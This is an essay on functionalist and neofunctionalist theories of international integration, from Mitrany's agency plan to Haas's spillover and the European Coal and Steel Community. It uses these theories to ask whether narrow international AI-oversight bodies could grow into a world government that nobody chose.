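# Functionalist and incremental integration as a route to supranational AI governance

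## Authority above states and how it can grow

Functionalism is a theory of how authority above the state can develop. David Mitrany, who gave it its classic form in the 1940s, held that governments should build such authority one practical task at a time, letting each task determine the form of its organisation, without an overall constitution. Neofunctionalism, which the political scientist Ernst Haas developed in the 1950s from the early years of European integration, adds that once states share one task, interest groups, officials and the common institutions push them to share others. Haas called this mechanism spillover. If both theories are right, a great deal of government could develop above states without anyone having decided to create it.

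Suppose fifty governments set up a small agency to test the most dangerous AI systems before companies release them. The tests require access to the data centres where companies train the systems, so members let inspectors in. Inspectors can't find undeclared data centres, so the agency starts a register of advanced chips. Some states cheat, so the agency gains a say over who may buy the chips. Forty years later, it licenses computing, polices the electronics trade, collects a fee on both and settles its members' disputes, and no government can leave without serious harm to itself. Could an agency gain this much authority without anyone choosing it?

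No such agency exists, but some national leaders support a first stage. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers asked the members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when the most advanced models cross capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not create an agency, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI had asked in June for a stronger organisation, through which the world could slow the development of frontier AI when necessary.

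### Sovereignty and the ways states share it

Sovereignty is supreme legal and coercive authority over a particular population and territory, a formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). A national parliament exercises sovereignty in this sense when it changes the speed limit on its own roads and no foreign body can overrule it.

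States can share some of that authority in two ways, delegation and pooling. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority by member states to an independent body, and pooling as joint decision-making among the states themselves. The owners of flats in a building delegate when they appoint a managing agent who can choose a plumber and pursue unpaid bills without consulting each owner first. They pool authority when they decide on a new roof by majority vote and an owner who voted against it still has to pay. How much states pool depends on the voting rule, on whether each state must ratify the result, and on how far the result binds them.

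A government that delegates authority to an international body risks that body pursuing its own agenda, while a government that pools authority through joint voting risks being outvoted. Hooghe and Marks scored 72 international organisations on delegation and pooling as they stood in 2010 and found practically no correlation between the two (r = 0.02), although popular debate tends to conflate them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, decides by simple majority in its main bodies, but its staff of about 300 do little beyond secretarial work. The Andean Community, a common-market project among South American states, has a secretariat that drafts legislation and can take members before a court, but the members keep their vetoes over final decisions.

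Supranational bodies also differ from intergovernmental ones in that they can bind a state against its will. An intergovernmental body acts only with its members' consent, so any member can decline to take part. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) is entirely intergovernmental. It takes every decision by consensus, and its conventions bind only the members that ratify them.

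The European Union, now with 27 members, is the most developed supranational case. National governments nominate the members of the European Commission but may not instruct them. The Commission proposes EU laws and takes governments to court for breaking them. In the Council, national ministers amend and adopt those laws, in most fields by a weighted majority and without a veto. The directly elected European Parliament amends and adopts most laws jointly with the Council. The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and its judgments bind the governments that lose before it. States thus pool authority in the Council and delegate it to the Commission and the Court. Haas, in his 1960s encyclopedia entry *International Integration*, gave particular weight to the Court, because when an independent judiciary has full jurisdiction over economic integration, opponents of an unpopular central decision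 cannot seek a national legal remedy.

### Conquest, constitution, accretion

Authority above states has most often arisen through conquest, as Haas noted. He excluded conquest from his definition of integration, which covers only change that does not rest on force. James Burnham, a mid-twentieth-century American writer, thought a world state could arise only through conquest. Despite its faults, conquest makes it clear who chose the outcome.

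Federalists want states to create a common government in a single act, by negotiating and ratifying a constitution that lists its powers. Albert Einstein wanted this for the whole world in 1946, with a clear-cut constitution approved by governments and nations, and a government that alone would control offensive weapons. This approach asks states to give up what they value most in one visible step, which any of them can refuse. Rousseau, writing in 1756, doubted that the sovereigns of Europe would ever federate without a revolution. Haas counted two direct attempts at political federation in post-war Western Europe, through the Council of Europe in 1949–51 and the European Political Community in 1952–54, and both failed. The West Indian Federation broke up in 1962, as national feeling in Jamaica and Trinidad was stronger than the expected rewards of union.

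Authority above states can also grow by accretion, which is slower than founding a government outright and requires less of states. They give a common body one task, later add a second, and later give it more control over the first, without ever having to decide whether they want a common government. Mitrany hoped that a spreading web of international agencies would bring peace in this way. Haas thought such growth came from unintended consequences, as people pursuing their own limited aims commit themselves to arrangements that happen to strengthen the centre. His entry gives the example of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), whose chief architects in 1948 did not intend an integrated military structure. NATO developed one in response to military weakness during the Korean War.

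The same entry also stresses that accretion can stop. People who notice where their earlier choices have led may welcome the result and push on, or regret it and scale back their aims. Haas saw little reason to think regret less likely. NATO's integration ran into trouble within about a decade, when its members disagreed over control of nuclear weapons. Realists, who hold that states put their own survival first, go further and expect governments to let agencies run postal services but resist wherever security is at stake. This objection applies strongly to AI. An AI agency's work would look technical because it would consist of test procedures and thresholds, but governments regard some of the systems it would test as military assets.

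### Scope and level

An international body can grow in scope, the number of fields it covers, or in level, the amount of authority it has in each field. Philippe Schmitter, a student of Haas, plotted the two as axes of a diagram and named the combinations, which Stumpf reproduces in *The further development of Neofunctionalism*. The last column of the table below applies them to an imaginary agency that tests AI models.

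| Scope | Level | Schmitter's term | An AI testing agency that... |
|---|---|---|---|
| wider | higher | spillover | begins to license chips as well, with binding decisions |
| wider | unchanged | spill-around | also issues advice on deepfakes and copyright |
| unchanged | higher | build-up | still only tests models, but can now block a release |
| wider | lower | muddle-about | discusses everything while its tests become optional |
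| narrower | higher | retrench | drops cyber risks but issues binding rulings on biological ones |
| narrower | lower | spill-back | loses testing to national authorities |

An agency that moves on neither axis has encapsulated: it goes on doing its original job with its original powers.

Real bodies come apart along these lines. SAARC has a broader remit than the IMO and scores zero on both delegation and pooling, while the IMO, with its narrower task, sits in the top tenth of the Hooghe and Marks sample for pooling. Even within the European Union the two can diverge. Börzel (2005) compared two areas of security that the Union had entered since the Maastricht Treaty of the early 1990s. It had taken on tasks to a similar extent in both, yet by 2005 much of justice and home affairs, including asylum and immigration, had moved under supranational rules while foreign and defence policy remained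 intergovernmental. (Börzel uses "scope" and "level" the other way round, a trap for anyone reading across this literature.)

Hooghe and Marks identify a possible check on a creeping world government. The broader an organisation's remit, the more its members delegate to its officials, but the less willing they are to give up the national veto. Governments keep the veto because they know that a body handling many subjects will eventually deal with one that loses them votes at home. Applied to an AI agency, this suggests that states would most readily accept majority votes if its mandate were narrow and technical, and would hold harder to their vetoes with each new field. However, the study compares different organisations at one date and does not follow any of them as its remit widens. The European Union, the sample's most extreme case of delegation, combines a very broad remit with a good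 deal of majority voting.

### When many agencies would amount to a government

Philosophers mostly define world government by concrete institutions and powers. John Rawls meant a unified political regime with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, thought it required at least compulsory dispute settlement, general disarmament, a global legislature backed by enforcement, and some centralised leadership. Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state is inevitable, defines it by a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, but adds that it could leave national armies in place and would not need a single leader whose decisions are final.

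Wendt's concession allows for a de facto world government, meaning global bodies that no act founded as a government but that meet all four of these tests: they bind nearly all states, they do so in many fields, they can enforce their decisions, and states cannot in practice leave them.

The first requirement is breadth, because a government deals with many subjects and with new ones as they arise. A single agency could acquire that range, as could several agencies acting together. A dozen agencies that ignore one another would not amount to a world government, however strong each is in its own field.

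The second test is compulsion, meaning that the bodies can bind unwilling states and make them comply. This does not require perfect obedience, since traffic laws have authority even though drivers break speed limits. But it does require more than consent by default. Since 1972 the IMO has routinely treated members as having ratified a new rule unless they object within a set time, which is much faster but leaves objectors unbound. The United States is already unwilling to accept global authority over AI. The White House science adviser told a summit in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). An oversight body would pass this test only if it could inspect American data centres while the American government held that view.

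An international body's independence depends on its funding and staff. If it relies on members' contributions and on officials borrowed from their ministries, a few large members can cripple it by withholding money, even if its formal powers are strong. A body with its own revenue and career staff can keep working when those members object. But independence alone does not make a body a government, since many central banks are independent too.

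The last feature is self-extension, which means the bodies can widen their own powers without each member's permission and members cannot realistically leave. Both conditions matter. An agency that overreaches will lose members if they can leave without severe harm, and members who cannot leave still know the extent of the agency's powers if it cannot expand its mandate. The treaty text won't settle whether this feature is present, since the right to leave may remain on paper long after leaving has become ruinous.

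### The links in the drift claim

The fear that narrow AI bodies would grow into a world government nobody chose is a chain of five claims:

1. States found a body, with the countries that matter inside it or within its reach.
2. It gains tasks beyond the one they founded it for.
3. It gains authority, so that its decisions bind and members lose their vetoes.
4. It resists reversal when governments change their minds.
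5. It passes all four tests, alone or together with other bodies.

Each link depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If every link had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three; at 50 per cent, about one time in thirty. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. They also describe a single body, and with many bodies there would be a better chance that at least one succeeded. Still, plausible steps do not by themselves make the final outcome likely.

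The words "nobody chose" add a further condition. Governments choose each step, such as a budget, a protocol or a new voting rule, but they must not have chosen the combined result. If they foresaw and approved that result, the process is gradual federation rather than drift, whether or not it is wise.

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analytics company Palantir, is the best-known person now voicing this fear. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe argue that AI-safety researchers and climate activists are unwittingly building the worldwide treaties, harmonised regulation and AI moratoriums that a future world ruler, whom they identify with the Antichrist, would need. Lichtenberg points out that this ruler closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel. That is a fair point about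 Thiel's motives, but it doesn't answer the argument, which can be made without the theology.

Thiel's evidence is more open to challenge. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that Thiel sees tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as features of a one-world system that already exists, and that he blames the Patriot Act, the US Treasury and SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, for making money hard to hide. But the Patriot Act is a US law and the Treasury is a US department. These are mostly tools that one very powerful state uses beyond its borders. Its power can be just as hard to escape as that of a supranational body, but it didn't require states to delegate authority to one.

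## Mitrany's functional plan, 1865 to 1945

### Agencies that already worked

In the early 1860s, a telegram that reached a European frontier often stopped there while clerks wrote it out, handed it across and keyed it in again. In 1865 twenty states met in Paris, agreed on common equipment, rules and charges, and founded the International Telegraph Union. In 1874 states meeting at Bern founded what soon became the Universal Postal Union. Its members treated all their lands as one territory for letters and charged roughly one rate for foreign mail. Each kept the money from the stamps it sold, so clerks no longer had to split the price of a letter between countries. None of this required a common parliament or friendly relations.

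Governments had gone further with rivers. In 1856, after the Crimean War, the European powers created a commission to clear the silted mouth of the Danube. They gave it two years to finish, but it was still operating in the 1930s. Its engineers dredged the channel, its inspectors policed the shipping, and its officials charged tolls to pay for the work.

Early in the twentieth century, the American political scientist Paul Reinsch surveyed more than thirty public international unions. According to *Tales of Function and Form* (Steffek 2011), he found legislative, executive and judicial elements in them, though sometimes only in rudimentary form. He also thought they could work only where nations already saw their interests as harmonious.

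David Mitrany, a Romanian Jew born in Bucharest in 1888, grew up in a country that barred Jews from politics, land ownership and teaching, and conscripted them but did not let them become officers. *David Mitrany and South-East Europe* (Ashworth, 2006) argues that this background probably explains his strong internationalism. He left for Hamburg in 1908 and by 1912 was studying at the London School of Economics, where the liberal thinker L. T. Hobhouse gave him the idea of organising society by function. In 1918 he was one of four Balkan experts who persuaded the British government to support breaking up the Habsburg Empire. His later work shows little of the faith in new borders that this policy required.

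From 1922 Mitrany helped to edit a long series of books on the economic history of the First World War. One was by Arthur Salter, a British official who had served on the Allied Maritime Transport Council, the body that shared out scarce shipping among the Western allies while German submarines were sinking it. The ministers and officials responsible for shipping sat on the Council in place of diplomats, so their agreements took effect directly in their own ministries. Some twenty committees of specialists worked on the details. Salter boasted that the Council had controlled what governments did without displacing their authority. Reading the other volumes, Mitrany noticed that countries on both sides had adopted much the same methods for supply and production, whatever their constitutions, so the task seemed to have shaped the organisation.

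He drew a gloomier lesson from the League of Nations, set up in 1920 to keep the peace. The League failed to stop Japan from seizing Manchuria in 1931 or Italy from attacking Ethiopia in 1935. Mitrany had seen one of the difficulties ten years earlier, in a book on sanctions. A boycott of an aggressor falls hardest on small countries and on those that share a long border with it, so they have a strong reason to cheat.

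In 1933 the United States Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation, to build dams, control floods, improve navigation and sell electricity in a river basin that covers parts of seven states. Congress gave the TVA responsibility for one river system. A constitutional amendment putting Washington in charge of the regional economy would have needed the consent of three quarters of the states. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim 2013) reports that Mitrany spent most of the 1930s in America and became an expert on the TVA, which he considered an inspiring success.

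### Neither a league nor a federation

Mitrany first set out the theory at length in *The Progress of International Government* (1933), based on lectures at Yale. He argued that governments had been learning to meet people's needs at home and were becoming what he called service states, but still thought mainly about armed conflict and the balance of power in their dealings with one another. He blamed the doctrine that all states are sovereign and equal. In his view, it let any government obstruct arrangements that would have benefited everyone, and it failed to deliver equality because the great powers made the important decisions without the small ones.

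Mitrany's solution was to start from individuals. He held that states exist for people and have no value beyond the functions they perform for them. Those functions were outgrowing national borders. Governments had begun to plan their economies, and because trade ties economies together, one country's plan kept upsetting another's, so the planning had to cross borders too. The Harvard Crimson's *A Political Optimist* (1933), an unsigned review, praised the passages on administration but found Mitrany inconsistent for building up an analogy between citizens under national law and states under international law, then explaining it away once he no longer needed it.

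Mitrany wrote *A Working Peace System* after resigning from a Foreign Office research group in 1942, and published it as a pamphlet in 1943. Preventing war had been a secondary theme in his work ten years earlier, but the Second World War made it the main one. He thought a new League would fail as the old one had, because it would rest on pacts that members would enforce only when it suited them.

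Federation was the fashionable alternative in Britain and America, and Mitrany gave more of his effort to opposing it. Some federalists wanted to unite neighbours, but neighbours may have few interests in common. Others wanted to unite democracies, which assumed that the members had the same idea of democracy and would keep it, although several democratic constitutions in Europe had just failed to stop dictators. A union built on an ideology would also give the countries outside it a reason to form a rival bloc. His more general objection was that a federation would be another state, with the old faults of states on a larger scale. Albert Einstein, who had become a close friend of Mitrany's at Princeton, wanted a federal constitution for the whole world, so they must have disagreed about this.

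### Form follows function

Mitrany's own proposal starts with a need that people in several countries share and that no single government can meet. The governments most concerned agree to create an agency and give it the powers and money for that one task. The nature of the task then determines the agency's members, the area it covers and what it may do. Mitrany called this "technical self-determination", and thought it made agencies easier for governments to accept because work could begin without first settling arguments about constitutional principle.

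Agencies would therefore differ in reach. A railway authority would cover a continent, because rail networks stop at the coast. A shipping authority would have to span continents, as shipping does. Aviation would need a worldwide authority, because aircraft can fly almost anywhere and need common rules wherever they land. Each country would belong to several overlapping bodies, each covering a different set of countries.

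Members of Mitrany's agencies would not have equal power. He rejected both one vote per state and a veto for everyone. All members would have a voice in an agency's assembly, but the countries with the most ships would have a larger say in the daily running of a shipping agency, so long as they ran it for the benefit of all. He expected smaller states to tolerate this inequality in a single service but never in a general government. By Hooghe and Marks's definitions, the plan combined delegation and pooling, but only within each agency's field.

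Governments would transfer sovereignty to these bodies in slices. A government that gave an agency control over river traffic, for example, would keep the rest of its authority. In *A Working Peace System*, Mitrany expected the real seat of authority to move as these slices accumulated.

Ashworth lists four advantages that Mitrany claimed for the method, of which only the last two bear directly on peace. The people who work in a service and those who use it would help to run it, and they know it best. Governments could proceed as fast or as slowly as their publics would accept. Populations whose needs the agencies met would gradually lose interest in nationalism. Governments that no longer managed essential supplies would find it harder to mobilise their economies for total war.

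### Coordination without a government on top

Mitrany knew that agencies for rail, shipping and aviation would constantly interfere with one another, and he sketched several levels of coordination. In *Liberal Internationalism and the Decline of the State*, Hammarlund (2003) reconstructs these levels from the 1966 edition of *A Working Peace System*.

| Level | Example | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
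| Single agency | Shipping | Run or regulate its own service |
| Related agencies | All forms of transport | Coordinate them through a joint executive or arbitral body |
| Groups of agencies | Transport, communications and resources | Arrange joint work as the need arose |
| Planning bodies | An investment board | Guide orders for ships and materials, and even out booms and slumps |
| Assembly of states | A body like the League Assembly | Debate general policy and voice public opinion, but not prescribe policy |

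Hammarlund finds the line between the groups of agencies and the planning bodies unclear, and the criticism seems fair. Mitrany set a clearer limit on the assembly, refusing to let it prescribe policy because it might then contradict the governments that sent delegates to it. Any recommendation would have to go back through each country's own political system. If an agency needed to take a new direction or wanted to reopen an existing arrangement, all the governments concerned would have to decide together in council.

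Mitrany left out an overall political authority mostly because an assembly that could overrule governments would have to become a government itself, and nobody could agree on what kind. Meanwhile, the telegraph and postal unions had worked for decades without an overall authority above them.

Hammarlund nonetheless concludes that in the long run the plan amounted to "world government by stealth", and some evidence supports this view. Mitrany once described functional arrangements as elements of "federalism by installments", and he admitted on a few occasions that world federation might be the ultimate goal, though too distant to discuss. He titled a 1959 address "The Functional Approach to World Government". Even an appreciative biographer, Anderson (1998), uses the same phrase for Mitrany's life's work in *David Mitrany (1888–1975)*.

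His favourite example, the New Deal, is awkward too. Washington created the New Deal's agencies one problem at a time and left them to generate others. In *A Working Peace System* he wrote that they had revolutionised the American political system and made the federal government a national one. He described this accretion with approval. However, the agencies grew up under an existing president, Congress and Supreme Court, which could gather in whatever power the agencies gained, whereas Mitrany's world agencies would have had no such centre.

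Mitrany wanted a great deal of government between countries but no world state. *David Mitrany on the international anarchy* (Ashworth, 2017) classes his functional plan as itself a form of anarchy in the international relations sense, meaning an order with no government over its members. Mitrany could have accepted a federation that people chose after generations of working together. But if his agencies had become a single authority that nobody had chosen and nobody could leave, they would have reproduced the swollen territorial state he was trying to get away from, and the plan would have failed by his own standards.

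Mitrany left one real safeguard against that by not letting agencies enlarge their own mandates. The investment board is the most likely to cause trouble, because steering orders for ships and materials across continents already gives it influence in many fields. It comes closest of all the bodies in the table to passing the test of breadth.

### Technical questions and political ones

Hammarlund illustrates the functional method with a joint authority for the Danube. Once the countries along the river had created it, he explains, discussion would be about the needs of shipping versus those of fishing, wildlife and power generation, instead of relations between nations. That would be an improvement, but the dispute would still be political, now between users of the river. Engineers can calculate how much water a lock needs, but that doesn't settle whether the bargemen or the fishermen should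 have it.

The oldest objection to functionalism is that it neglects democracy, and Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, accepts most of it. Mitrany assumed that international experts could identify needs, rank them and meet them without serious dispute, so he made no provision for democracy inside the agencies. But ranking needs is always contentious, and people who lose out to unelected experts may well feel that the result was imposed on them. A body that tests AI systems would face the same problem, since specialists can measure what a system does but have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

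Mitrany defended the separation of technical from political questions by appealing to experience, claiming that governments that planned their own economies had found it fairly easy. Pitman Potter, an American scholar of international organisation writing in the same years, had a better answer. Potter thought every political question had technical aspects and every technical question political ones, so subject matter could not distinguish them. They differed in method, which was scientific for technical questions and a contest of wills for political ones, and states decided which method to use. Once states had referred a matter to an international bureau and kept it there, he thought, the bureau's staff had some prospect of dealing with it on its merits. On this view, postal rates are technical because governments have agreed to treat them that way, and governments can change their minds.

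Theiler tries to defend the plan by removing technical self-determination from it. This leaves the claim that institutions work best when their form and authority follow their function, which does not require rule by experts. Voters could elect the people who run a river authority, and Theiler draws on several strands of democratic theory to argue that they need not share a deep common identity to do so. This is a good answer to the charge that functionalism must be undemocratic, but it weakens another part of the plan. Mitrany could do without an overall authority partly because he assumed that the agencies would have little of substance to fight about. If an elected transport agency and an elected food agency both wanted the same ships, each could point to its voters, and an unelected arbitrator would struggle to overrule either. The dispute could still go to Mitrany's last resort, a council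 of the governments concerned, but that would return it to the states.

### Loyalty, sovereignty and Morgenthau

Mitrany expected an agency's staff to grow proud of it, and the public to grow attached to the agencies that provided their food, transport and jobs. The telegraph and postal unions he admired offer little support for the second expectation. Britain, France, Germany and Russia all belonged to both unions in 1914, and Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables within hours of declaring war. Mail delivery is admittedly a much smaller service than the food supply and investment that Mitrany had in mind. But as Hammarlund points out, the agencies would draw their power from national governments, and Mitrany never explained why their work would make the nation-state less appealing. A government could, for example, take credit for cheap grain it obtained through an international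 board.

Functionalist ideas did better among officials. Steffek cites evidence that senior people at the League promoted them, and that international civil servants later took them so much for granted that scholars heard their own jargon repeated back to them. He admits that it is now extremely hard to establish whether ordinary citizens were ever persuaded.

The argument about mobilisation is that a government has fewer resources to start a war if an international agency manages the ships and stocks of raw material, regardless of people's loyalties. But a government set on war can seize the ships in its harbours.

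A related doubt is that an agency created without a constitutional fight can also be closed without one, as happened in an American example that Mitrany liked. In 1941 President Roosevelt banned discrimination in the defence industries by executive order and created a committee to apply the ban. Mitrany thought this had secured for black Americans as workers much of what the Constitution had failed to assure them as citizens. Congress ended the committee's funding, and it closed in 1946.

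Critics have often taken Mitrany to be announcing the end of the sovereign state. Hammarlund sees a contradiction in the plan, which relies on states to create, equip and direct the bodies that are supposed to supersede them, and whose success might strengthen those states. Imber (1984), in *Re-reading Mitrany*, argues that Mitrany's principal works take a more cautious and realistic view of sovereignty than the critics allowed, and offer practical hints on quietly getting round its restrictions. Rosenboim also thinks states would have remained powerful and sovereign in his scheme, with international bodies taking on what states did badly. Imber and Rosenboim's reading fits the council of governments and the powerless assembly better, but it fits less well with Mitrany's remark about the moving seat of authority. He probably never settled the matter.

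Rosenboim observes that Mitrany never clearly defined "need" or "function", which made the plan flexible but also left it open to almost any reading. Mitrany wanted private business to work alongside the public agencies, and from 1943 he advised the consumer-goods company Unilever on international affairs, but he proposed no way to hold companies accountable. He might have replied that critics were wrong to expect a theory. "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety," he said in a talk published as *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (Mitrany, 1948).

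Hans Morgenthau, the most prominent realist of the post-war period and a critic of schemes for abolishing power politics, shared the anxiety. In 1965 he recommended *A Working Peace System* to Kurt Dreifuss, an American campaigner for world federation. Dreifuss could not find a copy, so Morgenthau lent him his own. Dreifuss arranged a new edition in 1966, and Morgenthau wrote in its introduction that the future of civilisation now rested on the functional approach. Nuclear weapons had persuaded him that states could no longer protect their own people. His endorsement shows how badly he thought the world needed something like Mitrany's plan, but it is not evidence that the plan would work. By then Ernst Haas had rebuilt the theory around the politicians and interest groups that Mitrany had hoped to keep out of it.

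## Coal, steel and Haas's theory of spillover, 1950 to 1964

Haas based his theory on a working example, the pooling of coal and steel in Western Europe. On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed that France and West Germany put all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority whose decisions would bind both countries. Other European countries would be free to join. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning office, had drafted the proposal with a few colleagues. Neither country could arm itself without coal and steel, so Schuman could promise that a war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

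*Schuman Declaration May 1950* is close to Mitrany in method. It proposes action on one limited point and predicts that Europe will be built through concrete achievements, without a single plan. But it also calls the pooling of coal and steel a first step towards a European federation, which Mitrany would have disliked. Its readers knew where Schuman hoped coal and steel would lead, so the European case was never drift in the strict sense, although the governments that accepted the plan had agreed only to the first step.

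### What the High Authority could do

Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined the talks, and the six signed a treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951, text in the Luxembourg archive CVCE) gave the High Authority nine members. Governments chose eight, who elected the ninth. Members served for six years, decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government. Monnet became its first president in 1952.

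| Field | Power of the High Authority | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Levies | Tax coal and steel output at up to 1 per cent of its average value | A higher rate needed two thirds of the Council of Ministers |
| Investment | Lend to firms, demand their plans in advance, and bar outside finance for a project that relied on forbidden subsidies | Firms could appeal to the Court |
| Prices | Set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis; fine offenders up to twice the value of the irregular sales, and double that for a second offence | It had to consult the Council and a committee of producers, workers, consumers and dealers |
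| Output | Set production quotas in a "manifest crisis" and fine firms up to the value of what they produced in breach | The Council had to agree |
| Cartels | Declare price-fixing and market-sharing agreements void; fine members up to double their turnover in the products concerned | Firms could appeal to the Court |
| Mergers | Approve them in advance and break up those that went ahead unlawfully | Firms could appeal to the Court |

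The levy gave the High Authority an income that no single government could withhold. When it needed the Council's agreement, a majority was usually enough if it included a state that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. Mitrany had wanted a similar rule for shipping. An Assembly of national parliamentarians could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote. Governments kept control of wages, transport and most trade policy with non-member countries.

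The High Authority's powers proved weaker in a crisis than they looked on paper. By 1959 cheap oil and imported coal had left large stocks of European coal unsold at the mines, the kind of emergency the quota clause was meant for. The High Authority asked the Council to approve quotas, but the Council refused because the larger members preferred to manage their own mines.

### The army that failed and the treaties of Rome

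In October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army. The Korean War had led the United States to press for German troops, and Pleven wanted those troops in European units instead of a new German army. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952, and a draft constitution of 1953 would have joined the army and the Coal and Steel Community in one legal entity. Four parliaments had ratified the treaty by 30 August 1954, when the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to drop it without debating its substance. Gaullists refused to give up a national army, Communists opposed German rearmament, and several other parties split. West Germany rearmed anyway, inside NATO, where members kept their vetoes.

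The vote supports the realists' view of security. It is weaker evidence against spillover, because the army plan arose from the Korean War and American pressure, not from any problem with coal or steel.

The Coal and Steel Community carried on. A report by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe lists three agreements from the next five months: a draft on free movement for workers, an association agreement with Britain, and a deal on rail freight. In June 1955 the foreign ministers of the six met at Messina to decide what to do next. Monnet wanted to add more sectors, above all atomic energy. The Dutch foreign minister, Johan Willem Beyen, thought that integrating one industry at a time let that industry pass its costs on to the others, so he wanted a common market for the whole economy. The ministers agreed to study both ideas.

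Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, chaired the study. The High Authority's information service circulated an English version of the resulting report, *The Brussels Report* (1956), and noted that it would be the basis for drafting a treaty. On 25 March 1957 the six signed two treaties in Rome. One created the European Economic Community (EEC), with a customs union and common policies for farming, transport and competition. The other created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom).

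Beyen's complaint about single sectors is close to what Haas would call spillover. But it led to a negotiation and then to ratification by six parliaments, so the six countries joined the EEC knowingly. They extended integration beyond coal and steel but gave the new European Commission less power than the High Authority had. The Commission could propose laws, but the Council passed them, and the Commission had no tax of its own. The 1951 treaty describes the High Authority's role as "supranational", a word the drafters of the Rome treaties avoided.

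### What Haas meant by integration, and how he studied it

Haas published *The Uniting of Europe* in 1958, the year the two new Communities began work. He defined political integration as a process in which politicians, officials and interest groups from several countries come to give their loyalty to "a new centre", expect more from it and direct their political work at it. The centre's institutions have or demand authority over the existing states. The process ends in a new political community "superimposed over" the old ones. Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, points out that Haas did not say the new community would replace the states.

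Leon Lindberg, who studied the EEC's first years, offered a more cautious definition of integration than Haas's in 1963. He wrote that nations give up the wish and the ability to run key policies independently, and either decide jointly or delegate decisions to new central organs, which Hooghe and Marks later called pooling and delegation. Political actors also shift their expectations and activities to the new centre, but Lindberg left out loyalties and named no end state. His version is easier to test, because a researcher can see where a trade association opens an office but can hardly observe its members' loyalties.

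Niemann and Schmitter (2009) explain in *Neofunctionalism* that Haas and Lindberg focused far more on elites than Mitrany had, and assumed that a mostly indifferent public would let those elites pursue integration. Haas and Lindberg also assumed that the common institutions would have ambitions of their own, and expected integration to happen among neighbours in one region. In Haas's account, self-interested elites supported European institutions when they saw an advantage in it, and could change their minds about where their advantage lay.

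Haas compared the positions of political parties, trade associations and unions in 1952 with their positions in 1957 to see whether their views had changed. He then followed the member governments, the new European federations of businesses and unions, and the High Authority itself. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005) report in *Transformations in World Politics* that he relied on the public record and interviews. This was unusually detailed work for a field that mostly argued about the balance of power. However, Haas had no comparable group of countries without a Coal and Steel Community. The same people could have changed their minds because Western Europe was booming, or because France and West Germany were settling their dispute over the Saar, a coal-rich border region.

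### Who pushes, and why

Haas and Lindberg used the word spillover for several processes that later scholars separated and named. In functional spillover, pressure to integrate further arises when officials trying to run an integrated industry find that some policy outside it gets in their way. Haas reported that civil servants speaking for national governments in the Coal and Steel Community constantly had to harmonise their policies so that the integrated sectors could function, and that this required no commitment to a united Europe. He concluded that integrating a sector "begets its own impetus toward extension to the entire economy". In Lindberg's more formal version, governments act to reach a goal, find that they can secure it only by acting further, and so create a need for still more action.

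Niemann and Schmitter trace this confidence partly to economists such as Pierre Uri, the Community's chief economist, who thought that links between industries would almost inevitably lead to further integration. But these links only create problems, which governments can solve together, solve separately or put up with.

Political spillover depends on people who expect to gain from integration. Once a common body makes decisions that matter to them, unions, businesses and parties move some of their lobbying to it, and if they do well there they ask for more integration. The German Social Democrats were Haas's most striking case. They opposed the coal and steel treaty, partly because they feared that tying West Germany to the West would make reunification harder. By 1955 their leaders had joined Monnet's Action Committee for the United States of Europe, and in 1957 they voted for both Rome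 treaties. German unions had found the Community useful, and the party listened to them. However, reunification had also become a remote prospect by then, and the Saar's return to Germany at the start of 1957 had removed another grievance.

The unions had their own reason to want a stronger High Authority. The treaty gave workers a third of the seats on the Authority's advisory committee but left wages to national bargaining. Miners' unions applied the kind of pressure Haas described when they campaigned for a European code on pay and conditions, but governments never adopted one.

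Lindberg looked for political spillover among officials. The EEC's committees and working groups brought thousands of national civil servants into regular contact with each other and with the Commission. He thought they would get into the habit of seeking joint solutions, and this would make their governments easier to persuade. Scholars later called this process *engrenage*, the French word for the meshing of gears.

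In cultivated spillover, the pressure comes from the common institution's own staff, who want a larger role and are well placed to get it because they draft the proposals and talk to everyone. Haas distinguished three ways governments reach agreement. They can settle for what the least willing member will accept, split the difference, or, with the help of a mediator such as the Commission, swap concessions across related fields until each feels it has gained something. Haas called the third way "upgrading common interests".

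The best early example is the farm agreement that Lindberg studied. France refused to let the EEC move to its second stage without a common agricultural policy, while Germany wanted free trade in industrial goods and was wary of paying for French farmers. The ministers missed their deadline of 31 December 1961, stopped the clock and negotiated until 14 January 1962, while the Commission revised its package until all six member states could accept it. Both the Commission's skill and France's threat to block the second stage helped produce the agreement.

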